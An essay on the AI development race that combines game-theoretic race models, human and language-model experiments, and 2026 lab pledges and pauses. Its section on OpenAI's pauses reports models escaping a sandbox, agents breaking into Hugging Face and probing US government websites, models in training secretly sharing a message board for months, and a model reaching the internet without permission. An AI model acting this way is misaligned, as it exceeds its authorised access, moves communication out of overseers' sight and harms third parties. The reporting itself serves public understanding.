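| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | safe play never pays |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% |

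A player who is safe alone gets 5.4 points, so a unilateral cap lowers that player's payoff in all three versions. At 90 percent, though, the loss is only 1.4 points, and even a small chance that the rival will also be safe makes the cap worthwhile.

These thresholds change if players can vary their choices from round to round. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always safe, a player who is unsafe only in the first round wins by half a step. The risk of disaster averages only about 12 percent, and the player expects about 97 points instead of 59. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risks when players can vary their choices.

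A conditional cap is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is 90 percent. Two conditionally safe players stay safe and get 59 points each. A conditionally safe player who meets a racer is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards, so it finishes half a step behind. It gets about 16.6 points with no risk of disaster, more than the 6.8 it would get by racing from the start. When the risk is 10 or 60 percent, the equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe throughout.

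### What people did

The two researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race as a company competing against another participant's company. Both could see all earlier choices and each player's earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Participants got £2 plus a bonus for about 20 minutes. The prize for winning the race was 100 points, worth £2.

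Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculated what an evolutionary version of the game predicts when players respond strongly to payoff differences. The next table compares that prediction with how often participants acted unsafely after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Predicted unsafe play | Actual unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
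| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The prediction fails most clearly when the maximum risk is 90 percent. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent should have changed behavior almost completely, but it had no measurable effect. This was the main comparison the researchers had registered in advance. Their other registered hypothesis also failed, because participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble did not predict how often they were unsafe.

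The evolutionary model fit much better only when the researchers made its players respond about 200 times more weakly to payoffs and experiment more often. With that much randomness, the better fit is only weak evidence that people copy successful strategies.

People were less unsafe at 60 and 90 percent than at 10 percent, but this difference is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after behaviour didn't match their predictions. Its participants were also a different mix, with about 69 percent from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk in a regression.

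The rival's previous move was a better guide to what a participant would do. In the simplest regression that includes it, an unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. At the average level of unsafe play, that means the chance of an unsafe reply rose from roughly 46 percent to 67 percent. This fits many earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which people often reciprocate. It offers only a little reassurance to a lab that caps alone, because participants were still unsafe almost half of the time after the rival made a safe move.

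The effect is also uncertain. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that regression, the rival's move was associated with only about a one-third increase in the odds of unsafe play, and the result just missed statistical significance. The researchers warn that these associations don't prove that one move caused the next.

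The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just made safe moves, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression omits the player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were slightly more likely to make another. So the experiment suggests that falling behind can tempt a careful player to take risks, but it doesn't show that falling behind is the main cause of unsafe play.

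### What language models did

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself in 30 races, for a total of 60 companies. The table compares their first five rounds with those of the human participants. The last column shows which information best predicted each player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
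|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | none stood out |
| People | 56% | rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | maximum risk |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was unsafe between 73 and 83 percent of the time.

Most of the models followed a much narrower range of policies than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. The human participants used all eleven between them, but GPT-5-nano followed one of the same three patterns 95 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 followed only two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its games matched none of the patterns.

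Claude Opus 5 came closest to the benchmark for players who always make the same choice. It chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 percent, where two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano was equally cautious at both levels, so it passed up a larger payoff at 10 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose the unsafe option 70 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

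A language model can stay safe more easily when it plays against a copy of itself. If it always opens with a safe move, so does its opponent, and neither prompts the other to change. The human participants played against strangers, so the choice of opponent may explain some of the difference between cautious models and people.

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played a version with more companies, in which each round's income depends on how many of them are safe.

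| Companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of companies, although Han and colleagues' result for larger races suggests it might. But each combination of model, risk and number of companies had only ten races. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition. In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

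A short description of the company's executive often affected how the language models played more than anything that happened in the race. Changing the personality in the instructions from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had no such effect.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested only one model's understanding in detail, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but the study doesn't show that they do.

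### When a disaster hits everyone

In all of these experiments, only the unsafe player loses its earnings in a disaster, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster ends both firms' profits.

Private risk can make safe play look better than shared risk would. Suppose a single disaster in the human experiment destroyed both players' earnings, and a second unsafe player added no further risk. Against an unsafe rival, safe play would then be worth 5.4(1 − *p*) instead of 5.4, while unsafe play would still be worth 68(1 − *p*). Unsafe play would be the best response at any risk below 100 percent, as in the first section's two-lab game, so the upper threshold of 0.921 would disappear.

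The conditional cap would also lose its protection if a racer's disaster hit both players. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who finishes just behind a racer expects 16.6 points because only the racer can suffer a disaster. If the disaster were shared, that player would expect only about 1.7 points.

Han and colleagues tested a similar change in their own race by letting an unsafe player's disaster destroy its safe rival's earnings as well. This made little difference in short races, because a safe player who loses has almost no earnings to destroy. In very long races, unsafe play became more common. In the example without a regulator, copying now favours conditionally safe players only when the risk is above 50 percent, up from 25 percent, and always-safe players only when it is above 74 percent, up from 64 percent.

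If people act unsafely more than half of the time when a disaster would hurt only them, there is no obvious reason to expect more caution when the risk is shared. They might be more careful when a disaster would hurt others, but neither experiment tested this.

### Can these players stand in for executives?

The participants were risking a bonus of a few pounds in a game that took minutes. They were anonymous, couldn't talk to their rival or sign an agreement, and would probably never meet that rival again. Executives have investors, employees, regulators and reputations to think about, and they can spend months on a decision. It isn't clear which way these differences would change the results, because executives have far more to lose from a disaster but also far more to gain from winning.

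The overall rate of unsafe play is therefore weak evidence of how often a lab would race. The tendency to copy a rival's move is more likely to carry over to labs, because it appears in many other experiments. But participants always knew exactly what their rival had just done. A lab that learns of a rival's slowdown months later, or doubts that it is real, has much less information to respond to.

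Language models are worse substitutes for real labs than people are. Their choices can change a great deal with the wording of the instructions. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the model's later choices depended on which letter replaced which word, although the game was identical. Most models also behave within a narrow range, which would hide the disagreements that matter most between real labs. Language models are still a cheap way to try out the rules of a new race game before paying people to play it.

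## What laboratories have promised about slowing down

AI companies often announce in advance what they will do, unlike players in an experiment, who choose without communicating. Their safety policies, essays and interviews contain many promises to slow down or stop under some condition. How much a promise restrains a company depends largely on whether the condition involves rivals and on who decides whether it has been met.

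### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, came close to a unilateral cap. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter in which US senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise and demanded that Anthropic keep it.

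The policy promised to delay development "and/or" deployment, so the company could keep its promise by delaying a deployment without slowing development. The policy also allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. Otherwise the promise didn't depend on what rivals did.

In 2024 Anthropic added a clause to its safety policy saying it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would also publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The same reasoning applies in the first section's game, where one racer is as dangerous as two and a unilateral cap hurts the lab that keeps it without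 reducing the danger. If each racer instead adds to the danger, the clause permits a real increase in risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, released in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to tgtsite.pages.dev (2026), the new policy also committed Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

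Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei thinks the leading US labs are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. The remaining promise will therefore seldom apply unless Anthropic counts a few months as a significant lead, and Anthropic judges the size of its own lead.

Tying a pause to having a lead makes sense in Roussel and colleagues' model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large lead is a reason to keep racing when hazards are moderate.

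### What other companies wrote about rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a safe rival, and a team without enmity has no reason to cut its precautions to win. But the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind and itself judges the rival safe enough to help. It doesn't bind OpenAI when it considers the rival careless.

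The companies' later safety frameworks are closer to conditional caps. According to Sanders's letter, OpenAI promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place. The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

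That last condition matters because each lab in Polborn's race loosens its restrictions until they match the loosest lab's. A lab that always stays somewhat stricter than the rival it is responding to would stop before that point, but one careless developer could still lower the standard for everyone.

Sanders also quoted Meta's 2025 promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached Meta's critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. The threshold counts only dangers that Meta's model would uniquely make possible, so if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might no longer meet it.

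In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends its measures to the whole industry and says they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. That is a reason to want a joint cap, but it commits the company to very little on its own. xAI's 2025 framework is hardly a cap, because it mostly sets standards for releasing models, such as a maximum rate of dishonest answers on a test.

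Each company decides for itself whether its condition holds. In August 2026 OpenAI invoked the critical threshold for its unreleased model Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the company locked the model down and took extra precautions but had no interest in an extended pause. Sanders thought the promised moment to stop had arrived.

### Pausing if everyone else does

When Hassabis and Amodei discussed a pause at Davos in January 2026, the condition was that every competitor would pause too. That is a strict condition. If a lab has five rivals and each is 80 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 33 percent. With two rivals, it is 64 percent.

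Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, discussed the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition is easier to meet than the one at Davos because it leaves out developers far from the frontier, but "we expect" is weaker than a commitment. According to Scientific American, Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, emphasises how unusual it was for a market leader to offer to stop work on its most lucrative products.

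Companies may not be free to arrange such a pause themselves. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and according to a Lawfare article, uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests an industry consortium that could enforce coordinated delays under narrow antitrust exemptions.

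In July, employees of the leading labs signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to The AI Daily Brief, the letter also argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

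The signatories spoke for themselves, not their companies, so the letter did not commit any lab to a cap. They asked for the means to control the pace of development later, and many had a mild slowdown in mind. Dean Ball, for example, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who was more alarmed and compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

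### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he now wanted a slowdown, which he would have thought pointless in 2023. Models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so extra time would have been of little use. Current models show in detail how AI can go wrong. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

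His plan had three steps, and only the first was unilateral. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. The second step, limiting the rate of AI progress, required the companies in democratic countries to act together, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third required coordination with authoritarian governments.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Two of its five principles are caps:

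- A frontier model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- A company whose model crossed a capability threshold could not train or deploy it without matching gains in safety and security.

The other three concern risk assessments, embedded evaluators and mandatory testing, with a power to block both releases and internal training.

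Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety work and is between 16 and 23 percent as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time. Anthropic also postponed a training run. Amodei calls these steps experiments.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six model generations separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous point. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because a lab could continue its research with older models while it waited.

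Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do. But in the first section's game, a lab that is certain racing will end in disaster expects no payoff from racing, so it gives up nothing by stopping. The choice is harder at intermediate risks, where racing still looks worthwhile.

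Amodei also argues for acting before others do, which he calls the "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, good practices attract recruits, which partly offsets the burden of adopting them. It is less clear that a cap would attract recruits, since some researchers want to work on the most capable systems. Amodei admits that a company has more of this influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's rivals then join both the race to the top and the capability race.

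Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would go further and ban superintelligence permanently.

### OpenAI's limits and the White House accord

Altman responded to the September essay with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Later that month, OpenAI called for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

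On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to cap how far AI may surpass people, and to raise the cap as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the test for the first threshold should be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

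The essay states plainly that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. As worded, this commitment does not depend on what rivals do, though OpenAI wants them all to say the same.

In 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had said that stopping anyone from creating superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would take something like global surveillance. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI could refuse to build superintelligence and still see another lab build it. Its restraint would then fail in the third sense, because the world would be no safer.

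The White House accord of 29 September is the only one of these texts that several companies signed together. The heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI. Auditors might, however, make it easier to check whether the companies kept to a limit they agreed on later.

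### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

A lab's willingness to pause if everyone else does is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since players in either game would welcome a binding joint pause. In a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that was still free to race would choose to cap if its rival had already capped.

Labs' promises alone can't show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a lab gains by persuading its rival that it will cap, whether or not it means to. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about stag hunts in 1990. In the first section's game, a 50 percent risk produces a stag hunt, and a lab that secretly intends to race gets 4 if its rival caps and 2.5 if its rival races. A 20 percent risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and the same lab gets 6.4 if its rival caps and 4 if its rival races.

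Hammond thinks the labs feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". He argues that the danger is now very high, and that one lab stopping makes it easier for others to stop.

Irving's conclusion depends on both claims, because even in a stag hunt, stopping alone is worthwhile only if others see it and follow. Mowshowitz wasn't yet persuaded that stopping alone was right, though he had become much less sure that it was wrong.

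The companies' requests are somewhat better evidence of which game they are in than their statements about what they would do. Labs in a stag hunt mainly need to know that the others are holding back, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators and shared measurements would supply that knowledge. Going first also makes sense in a stag hunt but is useless in a single prisoner's dilemma, so Anthropic's 14-day wait also suggests a stag hunt, although it is too short to risk much.

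On balance, the texts of 2026 fit a stag hunt better. But Amodei's proposed law goes beyond assurance, since it would let the authorities block a company's training runs. That power is needed only if some lab would race while the others held back. A single lab that thinks the danger is small might do so even if all the others are in a stag hunt, and one such lab at the frontier is enough to restart the race.

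### Who gains from the promises

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* takes a less generous view of Anthropic's June offer, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it depends on rivals and at least one will always refuse. The author thinks the November steps, which no longer depend on rivals, have a different weakness because Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to resume.

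The first criticism is correct that a lab gives up little by making a conditional pledge, but this doesn't by itself show that the pledge is insincere. In a stag hunt, a sincere lab also gives up little, because it wants to keep its word once its condition is met. A public pledge also gives critics something to hold the company to, as Sanders's letter shows. However, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise before a pause became expensive, and it could do the same again.

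Other critics think the companies would profit from their own proposed rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that rules only large labs can afford would let them "close the club behind them". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argues that Anthropic's billions in revenue would keep coming in during a pause.

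Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a cap would cost AI companies less than they imply.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A company's position in the race can affect whether it prefers a joint cap. Suppose a cap would lock in market shares worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the laggard, while racing would give each an even chance at the whole prize of 10. If racing also carries a risk *p* of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, each expects 5(1 − *p*) from racing. The leader then prefers the joint cap at any level of risk, but the laggard prefers it only when *p* is above 20 percent.

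A leader's support for a joint cap is therefore poor evidence that it fears a disaster, and a laggard's support is better evidence. Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Amodei's September call within hours, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, did not. Backing a call commits a company to little, but the leader's wish to protect its position can't explain why its competitors joined in.

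Supporters of regulation answer that the rules can spare small companies. Lawfare cites bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups say the bills would still burden them. Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. If the risk depends on the most advanced models, exempting other companies sacrifices little safety. But a challenger would then face the full burden of the rules just as it caught up with the leaders, who had grown without them.

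## What happened when laboratories slowed down

AI companies have slowed down several times since 2022. Usually they held back a finished model, but in 2026 they also stopped or postponed training. The game-theoretic models lead to four predictions about such episodes:

1. Where racing is the only equilibrium, no lab caps alone.
2. Labs hold back when they come to think that the danger is much greater, because the hazard may then be above the cutoffs at which restraint pays.
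3. Rivals that don't slow down gain on the lab that does.
4. A lab that slows down alone does so briefly. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, a leader may hold back for a while, but it races again once its rival catches up.

The first prediction is hard to refute, because if a lab did cap alone, one could always reply that racing wasn't the only equilibrium. Common sense would suggest the third and fourth without game theory. The second is more informative, because a lab that cared only about beating its rivals would keep racing however dangerous it thought the technology was.

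### Restraint before 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei later said he feared that a release would start a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and Google and Microsoft rushed out their own chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

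Anthropic delayed a release but kept developing its models, so this was not a cap. OpenAI overtook it in public adoption, as the third prediction implies, and the delay postponed the race by a few months at most. How much Anthropic lost by waiting is unclear, since the company was little known and an early Claude might not have attracted as many users as ChatGPT did. OpenAI also had little chance to reciprocate, because Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly until March 2023.

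In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded a new AI company the same year. No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so this was OpenAI's existing plan rather than a concession. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model.

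No lab released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months ended, but at least one was training a competitor to it during that time. Someone who watched only the releases could have wrongly concluded that the labs had complied.

The labs' refusal fits the first prediction, but it fits a stag hunt equally well. In a stag hunt, a lab also races if it doesn't trust the others to stop, and the letter gave no lab a reason to think they would.

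### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026. Because they were so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the company let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June, while it built stronger safeguards. In October, Amodei wrote about the delay: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

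Amodei gave no figures, and he was defending Anthropic against a critic, so he had an interest in showing that it had given up a lot by being cautious. Still, the claim is plausible for a lead in released models, because four months is a large part of a lead of several months.

Anthropic's lead in actual capability was different from its lead in released products, because it could keep developing while it held Mythos back. In early October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, but only about four months after it released one. Customers comparing the two companies' products would therefore have seen a lead about half as long as Anthropic's actual one.

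The restriction may even have protected some of that lead, since other labs can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August OpenAI stopped some of its training after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment where a company runs models it doesn't yet trust (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI discovered only after that attack that models in training had been using a shared message board for months. Mowshowitz writes that this left many people far more alarmed.

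A second pause followed in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes it to an internal model that got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Associated Press instead linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

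| What OpenAI held back | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | escape from the sandbox | two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | the same | until 28 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | unauthorised internet access | until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | shelved for good, with GPT-6.2 Astra out by 22 November |

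The first three were halts in development, so they were closer to a cap than the Mythos delay was. But a company whose models have just broken into somebody else's computers has to repair its defences whatever its rivals are doing. OpenAI also tied the end of its September pause to better safeguards, not to a rival's progress. The pauses were short, which fits the fourth prediction, but probably for a reason unrelated to the theory.

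Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra hardly slowed OpenAI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz still described GPT-6.2 as forthcoming after 26 October, so OpenAI must have released it in the four weeks before 22 November. Customers waited a few weeks longer than planned and got a later version. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's opinion, and there is no evidence that the pauses made the model less useful.

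The August pause did no obvious commercial harm either. In the third quarter of 2026, which contained both pauses, Anthropic was the lab that struggled. Its revenue grew by 45 percent, down from 145 percent in the quarter before, and Mowshowitz thinks it did badly relative to OpenAI, partly because customers disliked several of its models and Astra was impressive. OpenAI had done most of the work on Astra before it stopped training. A pause hurts a lab commercially later, when it lacks the models it would have been training.

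In August the labs appeared to begin a mutual slowdown. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement. The comparison stopped fitting on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, two days after the incident that OpenAI gave as the reason for its second pause. Anthropic had obviously prepared the release long before, but nothing obliged it to wait.

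### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. By its own account, no accident forced the delay, which makes this the best test of the theory so far. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying the time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

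Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October in its *prospectus*, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, though most people heard of it from Amodei's essay of 30 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company told investors that it had delayed the run by more than a month to guard against theft. It also warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The newspaper called the delay a pause in training, which is slightly misleading because Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun.

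Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. The company still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but by the end of the month it was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

Anthropic also moved staff from capability work to security, monitoring and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved, and that more than 100 others, including some senior leaders, were following. The second group is only about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September, but people who can run a frontier training project are scarce. The transfers may slow Anthropic more than the postponed start does, particularly if the staff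 stay in their new jobs after January.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, given how close together the leading American companies are. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay looks smaller when measured against Anthropic's own acceleration. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, which spent part of the autumn inside the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double speed that stopped completely for six weeks of the year would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as in the year before.

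Anthropic didn't stop completely, and research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's other step, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. If the company kept to that rule while AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

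Amodei's "very substantial" refers to Anthropic's place among its competitors, while Lifland's two or three days refers to the date on which AI becomes dangerous. The two are compatible because a delay could set Anthropic back considerably and barely postpone that date. But Anthropic's main aim was to improve its security before the next model existed. If a thief would otherwise have stolen the weights, the safety gain is far larger than a few days' delay suggests.

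### What rivals and customers did

Google did not slow its releases. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site whose account deserves some caution. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's general index at the end of September.

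The dates rule out reading this as a rival overtaking a lab that had capped itself. Google had announced its first Gemini 4 model on 30 September, almost four weeks before Anthropic's prospectus, and must have started training all four models even earlier. Even if Anthropic had kept to its schedule, it would have had no new model to compete with Neon in November, because a model that began pretraining that month would not have been ready for customers until well into 2027. The two rankings also measure different things, and the top position changes often. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* observes that none of the three leading American companies has kept it for long.

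OpenAI's own essay of 30 November was friendly to the idea of limits, but it did not include a matching delay.

Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for eleven days when Amodei's essay appeared. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45, whereas a costly cap would suggest a fall. Tech Trenches points out that the shares had risen only about 7 percent in the morning, and that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close, which forces many funds to buy. Investors had also had five weeks to read about the delay in the prospectus. So the rise is not evidence that they liked the delay, and at most suggests that the details in the essay didn't frighten them.

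Usage figures are no more helpful. In August, customers of the developer platform Vercel spent nearly two-thirds of their money on Anthropic's models, while openly downloadable models handled more than half of the text. These figures predate the delay, and the choice of measure matters because a company can lose most of the traffic and keep most of the revenue. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter that ended on 30 September, which was also too early to be an effect of the delay.

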